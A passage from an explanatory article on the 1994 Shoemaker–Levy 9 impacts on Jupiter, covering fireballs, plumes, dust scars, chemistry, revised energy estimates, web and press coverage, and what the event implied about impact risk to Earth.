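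The G fireball was about 7 km across when Galileo's instruments first detected it, and its temperature was at least 8,000 K, hotter than the surface of the Sun. JPL's *Fragment of Shoemaker-Levy 9 Lights Up Jupiter's Night Sky* reported these results in October 1994. Galileo's infrared spectrometer followed the fireball for a minute and a half, until it was hundreds of kilometres across and had cooled to about 400 K. Chapman's *Galileo observations of the impacts* describes similar cooling for the fireballs in general, from about 8,000 K to about 1,000 K in the first minute. Telescopes on Earth measured about 750 K between 30 and 60 seconds after impact. The highest measured temperature was 24,000 K, for fragment Q1 (Martin and Orton 1997, in *Shoemaker-Levy-9*). Popular accounts sometimes attribute it to fragment A.

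Telescopes on Earth recorded a second brightening when the fireball cleared the planet's edge, and it peaked two to three minutes after impact. Hubble photographed the plumes from A, E, G and W, whose visible material rose 2,300 to 3,100 km above the clouds. Gravity alone governed most of the flight, so the launch speed follows from the height. Jupiter's gravity at that latitude is about 25 m/s², and an object that rises to a height h must start upwards at √(2gh):

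√(2 × 25 × 3,100,000) ≈ 12,400 m/s

At that speed, the plume takes about 500 seconds to reach its maximum height and another 500 to fall back. Most of the gas cooled to a few tens of kelvin as the plume spread, but dust in the K plume was still at about 400 K eight minutes after impact.

### Fall-back and the dark scars

The brightest infrared light came when the plume fell back into the atmosphere. The gas struck the air at many kilometres per second, and its motion turned into heat over an area thousands of kilometres wide. Methane and water in the heated gas reached roughly 1,000 K, and carbon monoxide generally reached 1,500 to 2,500 K. This "main event" began six to seven minutes after impact and outshone the rest of the planet at many infrared wavelengths. It was the third and by far the brightest of the light peaks described in *A simple model for the light curve* (Zahnle and Mac Low,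 1995). Harrington and Deming (2001), in *Models of the SL9 Impacts I. Ballistic Monte-Carlo Plume*, note that it was entirely foreseeable but that nobody predicted it.

Some observers also saw a brief flare about 1,000 seconds after impact, which is the time the calculation above gives for the fastest material to go straight up and come back. Harrington and Deming had an explanation. They modelled the plume as a swarm of independent particles and took the distribution of speeds from an impact simulation by Zahnle and Mac Low. In this distribution, the mass moving faster than a speed v is proportional to v^(−1.55), up to a maximum speed at which it drops abruptly to zero. The drop means that a definite share of the plume travels at the maximum speed, as a thin outer shell. The model matched Hubble's images best with speeds between 4.5 and 11.8 km/s, for which the shell's share of the mass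 is

(4.5/11.8)^1.55 ≈ 0.22

The shell therefore held 22% of the plume's mass and, because it moved fastest, 45% of the energy. So much material arriving at once would produce a flare. Harrington and colleagues later pointed out that such thin shells tend to be unstable, so the explanation depends on whether the shell could last the whole flight.

After the plume material fell back, it kept its sideways motion and slid across the top of the atmosphere. An object launched at 12.4 km/s can travel at most about 6,200 km sideways before landing, twice the maximum height of the plume, but the outer edge of the debris from the largest impacts was about 13,000 km from the point of impact. The debris left a dark streak near the impact and a broad crescent to the south-east, with the crescent's inner edge about 6,000 km away. A single scar could be larger than Earth, which is about 12,700 km across.

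The scars consisted of very fine dust, mostly carbon-rich material with some silicate, the main ingredient of rock. The dust lay high in the stratosphere and looked dark against the sunlit clouds. People could see it with small telescopes. The impact sites cooled within days. Winds stretched the scars into a band around the planet over several weeks, and the dust took years to disappear. Some of it drifted 25 degrees towards the equator in just over three years, which gave scientists a rare measurement of how air moves between latitudes in Jupiter's stratosphere.

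The plumes also disturbed the region of space controlled by Jupiter's magnetic field, where fast electrons emit radio waves. Predictions had ranged from a complete loss of this emission to an increase. At a wavelength of about 20 cm, it rose by about 20% and took many months to return to normal. Harrington and colleagues attribute the rise to shocks and electromagnetic waves that gave electrons extra energy or moved them closer to the planet. As two of the forecasters had expected, the ring of charged gas around the orbit of the moon Io did not change measurably.

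### The chemistry and what it left unexplained

Astronomers hoped that the impacts would bring up material from beneath Jupiter's clouds. The wavelengths of light that gas from the impacts emitted or absorbed showed that it contained carbon monoxide, water, methane, ammonia, hydrogen cyanide and several compounds of sulphur. It was much harder to tell which came from Jupiter and which from the comet. The heat broke molecules apart and the atoms recombined, so most of the products could have formed from either source.

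Ammonia is the clearest case of material from Jupiter's lower atmosphere. The amount above the G and K sites showed that these impacts had lifted air from deeper than about the 1-bar level. None of the fragments appears to have reached the water clouds expected much deeper, at 5 to 8 bars. The silicate in the dust must have come from the comet. Carbon monoxide was the most abundant new gas, at about 750 million tonnes, and the dust weighed up to a billion tonnes. Together they outweigh the original comet, which Harrington and colleagues estimate at about a billion tonnes, so some of the carbon in the dust may have come from Jupiter's methane.

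Early estimates of the amount of sulphur were far too high. Hubble's first ultraviolet spectra showed strong, unexpected signs of a molecule made of two sulphur atoms. Astronomers assumed the gas was at about 300 K and calculated that the G site contained some 100 million tonnes of it. A later analysis put the temperature at about 1,200 K, in which case 40,000 tonnes would produce the same spectrum. Press reports from the week of the impacts listed hydrogen sulphide among the discoveries, but scientists later disputed that detection.

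The lack of sulphur dioxide is harder to explain. Water survived the impacts, and in chemical models sulphur dioxide forms wherever water does. The models match the observations only if the comet's ice and sulphur were in separate places and did not mix in the plume.

Researchers also disagreed about the narrow dark rings that Hubble saw spreading from five of the impact sites at about 450 m/s. Andrew Ingersoll and Hiroo Kanamori proposed that they were waves travelling along the layer of water clouds. To carry waves that fast, the layer would need about ten times as much oxygen as a gas with the Sun's composition. That amount exceeds an independent limit on Jupiter's heavy elements, and other researchers explained the rings as waves higher in the atmosphere. No model has accounted for how the rings formed, how they travelled and why they were dark.

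Comet impacts may be the main source of the carbon monoxide in Jupiter's stratosphere. The gas stays there for about 300 years, and comets large enough to replenish it hit Jupiter often enough to maintain the amount present before the 1994 collision.

### How much energy the impacts released

The energy of a moving body is half its mass multiplied by the square of its speed. Take a fragment 700 m in diameter with a density of 500 kg/m³. Its volume is 1.8 × 10^8 m³ and its mass is 9.0 × 10^10 kg. At 60 km/s it carries

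½ × 9.0 × 10^10 × (60,000)² ≈ 1.6 × 10^20 joules

A megaton is 4.2 × 10^15 joules, so this is roughly 40,000 megatons.

The most often quoted energy for fragment G is 6 million megatons, about 150 times as much. That energy requires a mass of 1.4 × 10^13 kg, and at the same density the fragment would be nearly 3.8 km across. Even a ball of solid ice would be about 3 km across. Most later estimates of the entire comet's diameter are smaller than that.

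The figure comes from Eugene Shoemaker. At the end of the week of impacts, The Moscow Times reported his estimates of 6 million megatons for fragment G and 40 million for all the fragments together. It also reported his view that the original comet had been about 10 km across and had weighed about 500 billion tons. These figures are inconsistent, since a comet of that weight would have released around 200 million megatons. They were quick estimates given to reporters before anyone had analysed Galileo's data.

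In July 1994 it was reasonable to assume that the comet was large, and Shoemaker's figure for fragment G fits the sizes that astronomers first estimated from Hubble's images. Later images reduced those estimates to about 1 km or less, according to Astronomy's *Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9*. The plumes then seemed to confirm the larger sizes. Down To Earth's *Cometary conundrum* (1995) explains that most researchers had assumed bigger fragments would make bigger fireballs, so they concluded from the brilliant display that the fragments were several kilometres wide. By January 1995 new evidence suggested that they were much smaller.

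One argument for a large comet came from the heights of the four plumes that Hubble photographed. *Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9* (1995) used these heights to calculate the diameters of the four fragments, which all fell between 1.9 and 2.1 km. Scaling up to the whole comet gave a diameter of about 5 km and a total energy of 1.2 × 10^30 ergs, or 29 million megatons, with a wide margin of error. But plume height may depend very little on fragment size. In Zahnle's model, smaller fragments explode higher up, where there is less air to push out of the way, so their plumes reach nearly the same height as those of larger ones. If that is right, the method would produce four almost identical diameters whatever the true sizes were.

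*Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 fragment size estimates*, from Sandia, used the light from the impacts instead. It compared Galileo's measurements of five impact flashes with simulations, then used observations from Earth and Hubble to extend the results to ten more impacts. Fragments L, G and K were estimated to be more than 1 km across, but with a density of only about 250 kg/m³. The estimated energy of all 15 impacts combined was 300,000 megatons, less than a hundredth of Shoemaker's total.

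| Source | Main evidence | Diameter of the original comet | Energy of all impacts, in megatons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoemaker, in The Moscow Times | Estimate given to reporters in July 1994 | about 10 km | 40 million |
| *Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9* | Heights of four plumes | about 5 km | about 29 million |
| *Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 fragment size estimates* | Brightness of the impacts | about 1.4 km | 300,000 |
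| Harrington and colleagues | Models of the comet's break-up in 1992 | 1.5 to 2 km | about 480,000 |

The calculations from brightness depend on a simulation, because the fireballs radiated only a small part of the energy as light. Martin and Orton measured about 8.3 × 10^24 ergs of light from the G fireball, or about 200 megatons. The lack of detectable seismic waves also supports the lower totals. Scientists had hoped to detect waves passing through Jupiter, like those earthquakes send through Earth, but found none, even from L, the largest impact. Two groups calculated that an impact of more than 1.5 to 2 × 10^28 ergs, or roughly 360,000 to 480,000 megatons, would have produced detectable waves. An explosion of 6 million megatons would have been more than ten times that limit.

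Harrington and colleagues assign G about a tenth of the comet's mass. Combined with the two lower totals in the table, that share implies an energy of 30,000 to 48,000 megatons for G, close to the result of the worked example. The popular figure is more than 100 times too high.

Given the revision, Weissman was right that the comet was small and loosely built, but wrong to expect the pieces of each fragment to spread out and burn up separately. Galileo recorded a single flash and fireball from each impact it observed, so the material evidently arrived close enough together to explode as one body. The Sandia group correctly predicted visible plumes, but its example of a fragment 3 km across was far too large. Even fragment N left a mark visible to Hubble, although *Small impacts on the giant planet Jupiter* (2018) cites an estimate of only about 45 m for the fragment's diameter, slightly less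 than one of Weissman's snowballs.

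## How the impacts reached the public

### The build-up

Newspapers could print the dates of the collision months ahead. On 8 February, Stars and Stripes (1994), the newspaper of the American armed forces, told readers it would take place from 16 to 22 July. JPL published a timetable of the impacts with local viewing times. According to an article posted by NASA, JPL warned observers in southern California that they might have to wait until the evening of 20 July, when fragment R would strike. A few days before the first impact, The Independent told British readers to expect it at about 9 p.m. on Saturday and compared the energy to a million Hiroshima bombs. At about 15 kilotons a bomb, that is 15,000 megatons, which is closer to later estimates for a large fragment than were the figures newspapers printed once the impacts had begun.

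Astronomers had used the long notice to organise. American scientific bodies coordinated their funding for the first time and awarded more than $2 million, adjusted for inflation, to observe the collision, according to the historian Dagomar Degroot in *How a comet crash on Jupiter may lead us to mine asteroids* (Oxford University Press). Because the observatories were spread around the world, one usually had Jupiter in view when a fragment struck, which gave reporters a steady supply of new pictures.

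### The evening of 16 July

The first news travelled by e-mail. Fragment A struck Jupiter shortly after 4 p.m. Baltimore time. *Jupiter's Inferno* (Lemonick, 1994), in *Time*, describes that evening at the Space Telescope Science Institute, the Baltimore centre that operates Hubble. An observatory in Spain wrote that it had seen a plume at the edge of Jupiter, and teams in Chile and at the South Pole confirmed it. Hubble had photographed the plume about eight minutes after the impact, according to the times in NASA's *Shoemaker-Levy Daily Comet Update* (1994), but the pictures did not reach the institute's screens until about 8 p.m.

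Heidi Hammel, who led Hubble's visible-light observations, at first feared that the bright spot was one of Jupiter's moons. When the astronomers realised what it was, they cheered and drank champagne from the bottle. Hammel took a bottle upstairs to the Shoemakers and Levy. A few hours earlier, Levy had been telling people that the event would be scientifically important even if nobody saw anything spectacular.

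NASA held a press conference the same day. NASA's *Shoemaker-Levy Comet Observing Campaign Continues* (1994) lists the accompanying picture, which Hubble had taken at 5:32 p.m. The agency held another press conference at ten the next morning and at least one a day for the rest of the week. On Monday 18 July it added a special briefing at 4 p.m. for its new image of the scar from fragment G, which had struck at about 3:30 that morning.

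Television covered much of the event live. Degroot writes that the broadcasts captured one fragment after another colliding with Jupiter, but no camera could have shown the collisions live, because they took place beyond the planet's visible edge and Galileo's pictures arrived much later. Viewers saw images of plumes and scars that were minutes or hours old, and watched astronomers react to them.

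### Pictures on the web

The World Wide Web was five years old and had about 2,700 sites, according to Degroot in Bartels's *How a Viral Comet Crash Into Jupiter Helped Popularize the Internet*. One of them was a page about the comet that Ron Baalke, a software engineer at JPL, had created in June (Baalke 2014, *Comet Shoemake-Levy 9 20th Anniversary*). It began as a volunteer project, and more than 50 observatories sent him images. According to JPL's staff newspaper, a picture of fragment A from the Calar Alto observatory in Spain was on the page three hours after the impact, and pictures of fragment Q took only one hour. If these times are right, people with a web connection could see the first impact almost an hour before the Hubble team in Baltimore saw its own pictures.

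Few of NASA's computers were ready for the demand. Syed Towheed, who coordinated web development at a data centre at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, described the week in *NASA's Use of the World Wide Web* (1994). By the morning of Monday 18 July, the servers at JPL and the Space Telescope Science Institute were turning users away, and people around the world were writing to Goddard to ask where the pictures were. Towheed and a colleague put together a dozen images by midday and announced them online that night. By nine the next morning, their server could no longer answer requests. They moved the pictures to another machine within three hours, replaced full-size images with thumbnails 100 pixels wide and left out film clips. In Baltimore, traffic filled the institute's internet connection, and access remained very slow for about a week and a half.

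The staff of the three sites counted the requests, though not all for the same dates:

| Site | Dates in July 1994 | Files sent | Separate machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPL | 16–22 | 1,123,930 | not given |
| JPL | 8–31 | 1,916,857 | 47,558 |
| Goddard | 18–27 | about 420,000 | 9,733 |
| Space Telescope Science Institute | 17–28 | perhaps 400,000 | not given |

The figures for JPL come from Baalke, Lighty and Christenson (1996) and from NASA's *World-Wide Web Access Statistics for JPL Comet Shoemaker-Levy Home Page* (1994), and the others from Towheed. The institute's figure is probably too low, because the institute lost one of its logs when a server failed. Towheed put the total for the three sites between 15 and 27 July at just over 2 million, but he did not have JPL's logs, so he estimated its share at 1.2 million. JPL's daily counts for those dates add up to 1.62 million, which raises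 the total to about 2.4 million.

These numbers are counts of requested files, and opening a page with ten pictures produced eleven requests. Degroot's statement that more than 2.5 million "Internet users" looked at NASA's images during the week can therefore be right only if almost every user fetched just one file. JPL and Goddard together recorded about 57,000 machines, some probably counted at both sites, and each machine fetched about 40 files on average. Several people may have shared a machine, so there could have been more than 57,000 viewers, but probably far fewer than 2.5 million.

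Many of the people who sent requests to JPL must have done so from work or university. American universities and colleges made 24% of the requests, American companies 18% and US government offices 11%. Germany made 6%, the most of any country outside the United States.

Most people still learned about the impacts from television and newspapers, and news coverage came to include the web itself. *Science* put Baalke's web page on its cover in August, and *Newsweek* featured it in September. Degroot told Bartels that such coverage made the internet better known among the majority who were not yet online.

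### An unusually easy story to cover

Nobody seems to have published a count of the week's newspaper stories, broadcast hours or viewers, so the size of the coverage is known only from examples. News agencies spread the story widely. The Oregon Daily Emerald (1994), the University of Oregon's student newspaper, ran an Associated Press report on 19 July. NASA recorded press coverage on numbered videotapes, and *Comet impact tape 9* (1994) covers the day after the last impact.

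Editors knew the dates in advance, and the impacts continued for almost a week, which gave reporters something new to write every day. The Associated Press could already report that three fragments would soon hit nearly the same spot within 20 hours, because they were due ten hours apart and Jupiter rotates about once every ten hours. Hammel told the agency to expect "boom, boom, boom". If all the fragments had struck within an hour, disappointing or ambiguous first pictures might have ended the coverage. Instead, the largest explosions came after a smaller one had surprised the astronomers.

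People could also see the impact marks for themselves. According to a bulletin on NASA's website, amateurs reported seeing the marks from fragments G and H through telescopes with apertures of only 2.4 or 3 inches (6 to 8 cm). The Los Angeles Times' *Amateur Stargazers Scope Out Cosmic Crash* (1994) reported that several hundred people queued on the first evening at telescopes that a JPL astronomy club had set up in Pasadena. Most had gone home before a dark patch appeared at around 10 p.m. One club member needed 30 seconds to convince himself he was seeing it, and compared it to looking at a coin at the bottom of a swimming pool. The marks became much easier to see two days later.

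Comparing the scars on Jupiter to Earth helped the public picture the scale of the impacts, since megatons mean little to most readers. The largest scars were about as wide as Earth, but journalists sometimes misunderstood what they were. A fact box in The Christian Science Monitor's *COMET FACTS* (1994) described "holes" up to the diameter of Earth, when the marks were actually patches of dust.

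No one was hurt, so reporters could treat the collision as a spectacle. Astronomers could celebrate on camera, and Hammel could joke that Jupiter had a black eye. The lack of victims probably made the story more enjoyable, but it may also have reduced the attention people paid to it. Pew Research Center's *Younger Americans and Women Less Informed* and a related Pew analysis report that Americans paid most attention to disasters and US military action. The findings come from Times Mirror news surveys of more than 75,000 Americans, mostly conducted between 1989 and 1995. The collision looked like a disaster but gave people none of the usual reasons to follow one, such as victims to rescue or a cause to investigate.

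Degroot also thinks the timing helped. By 1994 most people had heard that an impact might have killed the dinosaurs, and the 25th anniversary of the first Moon landing fell on 20 July, midway through the week of impacts.

### From Jupiter to Earth

Before the collision, Sagan and Ostro (1994) observed in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* that the public was already paying considerable attention to past and future impacts on Earth. During the week of the impacts, reporters asked what a fragment would do if it hit Earth. Eugene Shoemaker told the Associated Press that one like G would leave a crater large enough to cover Rhode Island and raise dust that would darken the Sun, but would do less damage than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. The same report gave an inflated figure of 6 million megatons for G, so readers were imagining a much larger object than the one that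 had hit Jupiter.

The Los Angeles Times' *Cosmic Collision Has Earthlings Looking Skyward*, published on 24 July, used the impacts to tell a story about Earth. It opened by calling the collision "a possible preview of the fate of Earth". The reporter then claimed that the impacts were giving new respectability to scientists who wanted to find and ward off dangerous objects. As evidence, the reporter wrote that a House committee had voted that week to require NASA to catalogue such objects, and that several prominent scientists had been quietly lobbying the US Air Force Space Command to join the search. Unnamed congressional sources expected the Command to make its early-warning satellites and at least one telescope available early in 1995.

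The reporter mentioned the vote and the plumes on Jupiter in the same sentence but did not say that one had caused the other. The article included no explanation of the vote from any member of Congress. It mentioned the earlier studies for Congress only when introducing two scientists, David Morrison and Gregory Canavan, and it left out the hearing of March 1993, so a reader could easily have concluded that Congress had just discovered the subject. The reporter was more careful about the status of the proposal, writing that NASA would have a decade to complete the catalogue if the measure was adopted that autumn, but did not say who would pay.

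Most of the people quoted wanted a search. Canavan, of Los Alamos, estimated that small telescopes around the world would cost about $10 million a year and active defences another $50 million. He said that nuclear explosives would be unnecessary with a century's warning. The gentler methods, which he called "cosmic croquet", included pushing an asteroid aside with a rocket carrying a few tons of lead, or attaching a sail that sunlight would push. Shoemaker supported an early-warning system but doubted that missiles would work against a comet, because dust and gas would make the nucleus hard to hit and an explosion might push it towards Earth. The coverage gave half a sentence to Edward Teller's proposal to use hydrogen bombs and quoted nobody defending it.

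Morrison supplied the figures. An impact that killed a quarter of humanity could be expected about once in 500,000 years, so each person's risk of dying in one was

¼ × 1/500,000 = 1/2,000,000 per year

He put the lifetime risk at about 1 in 20,000, comparable to the risk of dying in an earthquake or a plane crash. The yearly figure gives that result only over a 100-year life. Over 75 years it gives about 1 in 27,000, a small difference given how uncertain both inputs were.

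The reporter then gave a very different estimate from Shoemaker, who said that an object the size of the comet might hit Earth about once in 100 million years. Shoemaker was thinking of a comet about 10 km across, whereas Morrison's estimate was for much smaller and more common objects. The reporter did not explain this, so a reader who noticed both figures could not have told whether the danger was 200 times smaller than Morrison had said.

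The reporter gave the sceptics less space, writing that many scientists doubted the risk and strongly opposed any attempt to shoot objects down, but quoting only one of them. Mark Sykes, an astronomer at the University of Arizona, said he would worry more about a car wreck, a plane crash or "a bad can of Spam". His joke ignored Morrison's main point, that an impact could kill billions of people at once. Morrison himself relayed a more serious objection, saying his colleagues thought it "absolutely crazy" to spend public money on something that happens once in hundreds of thousands of years. Nobody objected that a search would take money from other research.

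The report ended with Lucy McFadden, an astronomer at the University of Maryland, who said that if an object was already on its way, "the statistics are irrelevant". She had a point, because a particular asteroid either will or will not hit Earth in the next century, and astronomers could find out which by taking a census. But closing with her quote meant that the story both began and ended with the threat. The reporter treated the dispute over weapons fairly and presented the scientists who preferred gentler methods as having the stronger case. On whether the danger justified spending any money, the report included data from the advocates but only a quip from the sole critic.

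Other publications drew the same lesson in the following months. The editor of the magazine of The Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration, wrote in 1994 that the collision had captured the public's imagination both as a spectacle and through its "lessons for us on Earth". Smithsonian magazine's *Phenomena, Comment & Notes* reminded readers that Earth could be hit too.

### What the public thought

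No pollster appears to have asked the same questions about the impact hazard before and after July 1994. The best evidence from before the impacts is Paul Slovic's survey of Oregon students, only 6% of whom expected a catastrophic impact within 50 years. Without a comparable survey afterwards, we cannot tell whether the comet changed that figure. The Times Mirror surveys do not settle the question, because a person can follow a news story very closely without concluding that Earth is in danger.

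Degroot writes that the impacts led politicians, journalists and ordinary people to seriously consider the danger to Earth for the first time. This is wrong about politicians and journalists, given the House request of 1990 and the *Newsweek* cover of 1992. It may be true of ordinary people, but the evidence is anecdotal. In Pasadena, for example, one visitor worried about asteroids while handing out leaflets for space colonies, and another wanted to know whether the collision would affect people born under Sagittarius.

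The most interested people kept looking for months after the impacts. Requests to JPL's server averaged about 160,000 a day during the impacts, 16,000 in August and fewer than 7,000 in October. They were still at about 5,000 a day the following spring, according to NASA's *Comet SL9 Home Page Tops 4 Million Accesses* (1995). By then the web had many more users than in July.

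## What the impacts showed about the danger to Earth

The collision left no doubt that comets still strike planets. It added very little to what astronomers knew about how often one strikes Earth, because they had estimated that rate from craters and counts of nearby asteroids. They learned more from the scars on Jupiter about the damage an impact can do.

### Where the estimates for Earth came from

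Shoemaker, Wolfe and Shoemaker (1990), in *Asteroid and comet flux in the neighborhood of Earth*, multiplied two numbers to find how often large asteroids hit Earth. They calculated that an average Earth-crossing asteroid had a 4.2 × 10^-9 chance of hitting Earth in any one year. They also estimated that about 1,030 of these asteroids were larger than 1 km, although searches had found only about 6% of them. The rate was therefore

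4.2 × 10^-9 × 1,030 ≈ 4.3 × 10^-6 per year

or one impact every 230,000 years, with an uncertainty of about 60% either way.

They compared this result with the craters on Earth. The asteroids and comets they had counted should produce 4.9 × 10^-15 craters wider than 20 km per square kilometre per year, or one every 400,000 years over Earth's 510 million km². The geologist Richard Grieve had found a rate consistent with this from craters formed in the last 120 million years. In *The Risk to Civilization From Extraterrestrial Objects*, Chapman (1996) wrote that the telescopic estimates agreed with the ages of craters on the Moon and Earth to better than a factor of two. In *Dealing with the impact hazard*, Morrison (2002) derived the rate from the same two kinds of evidence and used the collision with Jupiter only to model the effects of impacts.

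The best-known risk figures also predate the collision. Morrison and colleagues had drafted their assessment by August 1993, and Chapman and Morrison's article in *Nature* came out in early 1994.

### How often such a comet hits Jupiter and Earth

In the week of the impacts, Eugene Shoemaker told the Los Angeles Times that an object the size of the comet might hit Jupiter every 1,000 years and Earth about once every 100 million years. He and colleagues had given the same rate for Earth in 1990 for comets larger than 10 km, about the size he thought this one had been.

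Jupiter is a larger target than Earth, and its gravity pulls in objects that would otherwise miss. The effective target area of a planet of radius R is

πR² × (1 + v_e²/v²)

where v_e is the planet's escape velocity and v is the object's speed before the planet's gravity accelerates it. Takata, Ahrens and Harris (1995), in *Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 Fragment and Progenitor Impact Energy*, used an escape velocity of 57.2 km/s and an approach speed of 10 km/s, typical of the comets near Jupiter. Gravity then enlarges the target 34 times. Jupiter's disc is also about 125 times as large as Earth's, while Earth's gravity enlarges its own target only about 1.5 times for a typical asteroid. If equal numbers of objects passed through each square kilometre of space near the two planets, Jupiter would receive about 34 × 125 / 1.5 ≈ 2,800 times as many impacts.

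Published rates vary partly because they cover comets of different sizes. Takata and her co-authors took the comet to be 5 km across. Asphaug, Dones and Schenk cite an estimate for all comets larger than 2 km. Harrington and colleagues give a rate for comets as large as Shoemaker–Levy 9, whose size they estimate at 1.5 to 2 km.

| Source | Size of comet | Average interval on Jupiter | Average interval on Earth |
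|---|---|---|---|
| Shoemaker, in the Los Angeles Times | about 10 km | 1,000 years | 100 million years |
| Takata and colleagues | 5 km | 4,900 years | 50 million years, for any impact of equal energy |
| Asphaug and colleagues | more than 2 km | 1,300 years | not given |
| Harrington and colleagues | 1.5 to 2 km | a few centuries | not given |

Takata and colleagues assumed that the number of comets above a given diameter falls with the square of the diameter. If that also holds for smaller comets, comets 1.5 km across hit Jupiter about 11 times as often as comets 5 km across, or once every 440 years. Shoemaker's estimate of 1,000 years is therefore more accurate for the comet's real size than for the 10 km object he had in mind.

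Shoemaker's figure for Earth is misleading for the real comet. Morrison told a meeting of astronomers in the autumn of 1994 that an impact of 100,000 to 1 million megatons happens on Earth every 100,000 to 300,000 years, Smithsonian magazine reported. Later estimates of the comet's total energy, 300,000 to 480,000 megatons, fall within that range. Impacts with the energy of the whole comet therefore probably happen on Earth at least a hundred times more often than Shoemaker's comparison implied. The correction comes from better measurements of the comet, since the estimated rate of impacts on Earth did not change.

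Old drawings of Jupiter provide a rough check on how often such impacts happen. According to Takata and colleagues, the astronomer Thomas Hockey searched observations going back to 1781 and found no mark as large as the scar from fragment G. (A spot that Giovanni Cassini drew in 1690 may have been an impact scar.) Yet in a poll at the 1994 meeting, 90% of the astronomers who responded thought that such bombardments happened every 100 years or even every 10. Assuming observers would have noticed the scars, the chance of seeing none in the 213 years before 1994 is 12% if bombardments happen every 100 years on average, and less than one in a billion if they happen every 10. Shoemaker (1995), in *Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 at Jupiter*, judged that such an event probably occurs less than once a century.

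### How much one event should change the estimate

Suppose that before July 1994 an astronomer believed a comet like Shoemaker–Levy 9 hits Jupiter once every 1,000 years on average, but was very unsure. Statisticians often describe uncertainty about a rate with a gamma distribution, which has a shape a and a length of time b. The average rate is a/b, and a larger a means greater confidence. With a = 1 and b = 1,000 years, the astronomer is 90% sure that the true average interval between impacts is between about 330 and 19,500 years.

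After n events in T years of observation, Bayes' rule gives a new gamma distribution with an average rate of

(a + n) / (b + T)

For one event in about 30 years of good observation, this is

(1 + 1) / (1,000 + 30) ≈ 0.0019 per year

or once in 515 years. The estimated rate has almost doubled. The 90% range is now from about 220 to 2,900 years, so the astronomer can rule out the very long intervals but is still unsure of the rate.

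The estimated rate doubles only because the astronomer knew so little beforehand. With a = 10 and b = 10,000 years, the starting average is the same but more certain, and the event raises it by only 10%. Counting all 213 years of drawings as good observation gives an interval between impacts of about 610 years instead of 515. Thirty years without an impact would have lowered the original estimate by just 3%. The example uses Shoemaker's figure of 1,000 years for convenience, but he gave it after discovering the comet, so he had probably already taken the discovery into account.

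Little of the increase carries over to Earth, because most of the objects that hit the two planets are different. Takata and colleagues describe Jupiter's impactors as largely short-period comets, whereas about 75% of Earth's are asteroids and 25% are comets. Even if the rate for comets doubled at Earth too, the total would increase only to

0.75 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.25

times its previous value. That 25% is less than half of the uncertainty that Shoemaker and his co-authors had attached to their rate for asteroids in 1990. It is also too high, since astronomers had separate evidence about comets near Earth. They had already counted many asteroids and craters, so their estimate for Earth resembles the example with a large a, which a single event barely changes.

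### Impacts on Jupiter since 2009

On 19 July 2009, Anthony Wesley, an amateur astronomer in Australia, found a new dark scar on Jupiter, left by an object that nobody had detected before it hit. Astronomers later concluded that the object was probably an asteroid 200 to 500 m across, which weakened the assumption that almost everything that hits Jupiter is a comet.

Amateurs have since recorded much smaller objects hitting Jupiter as flashes lasting a second or two. *First Earth-based Detection of a Superbolide on Jupiter* (2010) describes the first, from June 2010, and notes that astronomers knew the impact rate poorly. Craters on Jupiter's moons implied about one such impact a year, while another method gave 30 to 100. The five flashes recorded in the eight years to 2017 mean a rate of at least 0.63 a year. *Small impacts on the giant planet Jupiter* estimates 4 to 18 detectable impacts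 a year after allowing for the hours when nobody was watching. *The Collisional Evolution of the Primordial Kuiper Belt* (2023) gives 10 to 65 a year for objects at least 5 to 20 m across.

A flash on Jupiter in October 2021 was the most energetic since 1994. *Detection of an extremely large impact flash on Jupiter* (2022) uses it to estimate that impacts of at least 1 megaton happen there 1.3 times a year, with a possible range of 0.2 to 4.4. The range is wide because the estimate, like the one in the worked example, relies on a single event. Objects of similar mass hit Jupiter 100 to 1,000 times as often as they hit Earth.

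The flashes came from objects far smaller than the comet, so they cannot confirm how often a comet of its size hits Jupiter. They may still help with estimates for Earth, because they indicate how many comets of 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes exist, and some of these could reach Earth.

### A lower threshold for global disaster

Chapman thought the collision should raise estimates of the harm an impact would do to Earth. He and Morrison had proposed that an asteroid about 1.5 km across was the smallest likely to threaten civilisation, though this threshold was very uncertain. On Jupiter, fragments less than 1 km across had produced dark clouds as wide as Earth. A similar cloud on Earth would have wrapped around the planet and, with no room left to spread, might have lasted a couple of years. Chapman expected it to block enough sunlight to ruin harvests worldwide, though he acknowledged that nobody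 had finished the calculations. He thought the evidence probably lowered the impact energy that would guarantee a global catastrophe to 1 million megatons or less.

He assumed the largest fragments carried roughly the energy of a 1.5 km asteroid hitting Earth at 20 km/s. Later estimates are lower. At that speed, a stony asteroid about 800 m across would have the energy of a 40,000-megaton fragment. The lower estimates strengthen his argument because they mean less energy made the clouds. However, the comparison between planets is imperfect because some of the dust may have formed from Jupiter's methane, which is scarce in Earth's air, while an asteroid striking Earth would throw up rock from the ground.

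The risk of a global disaster depends strongly on how large an asteroid must be to cause one. Shoemaker and colleagues had estimated that asteroids larger than 1 km hit Earth about six times as often as those larger than 2 km. On that trend, lowering the threshold for a global disaster from 1.5 km to 1 km nearly triples the expected frequency. The scars on Jupiter could therefore reasonably change an astronomer's view of the danger more than the fact that the collision happened.

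### Crater chains, comet trains and airbursts

The comet also helped explain straight lines of craters that the Voyager spacecraft had photographed on Jupiter's moons Callisto and Ganymede. McKinnon and Schenk (1995), in *Estimates of comet fragment masses from impact crater chains*, note that debris from a large impact can make similar chains, but nobody could find the large craters it would have come from. Jay Melosh and Paul Schenk had proposed in 1993 that Jupiter tore comets apart and that the pieces then struck the moons one after another. From the chains on Callisto, Asphaug and colleagues report an average of one break-up every 270 years over the last 4 billion years. Over the same period, comets larger than 2 km hit Jupiter directly about once every 625 years on average.

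A train of fragments would not bombard Earth as it did Jupiter. Shoemaker–Levy 9 was orbiting Jupiter, so its pieces all came back to the planet. The pieces of a broken comet orbiting the Sun would cross Earth's path over hours or days, and Earth moves its own diameter in about seven minutes, so most would miss. But if a comet broke up near the Sun and left a narrow stream of debris across Earth's orbit, Earth could suffer several impacts years apart, because it returns to the same part of its orbit each year.

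The plume models developed for Jupiter also apply to airbursts, in which an object explodes in the atmosphere before reaching the ground. Harrington and colleagues reproduce a comparison by Mark Boslough and David Crawford (1997), of the Sandia group that had forecast visible plumes. It sets a simulated plume on Jupiter beside an eyewitness's painting of the 1947 meteorite fall at Sikhote-Alin in Siberia. Objects of very different sizes can leave a column of hot gas along their path.

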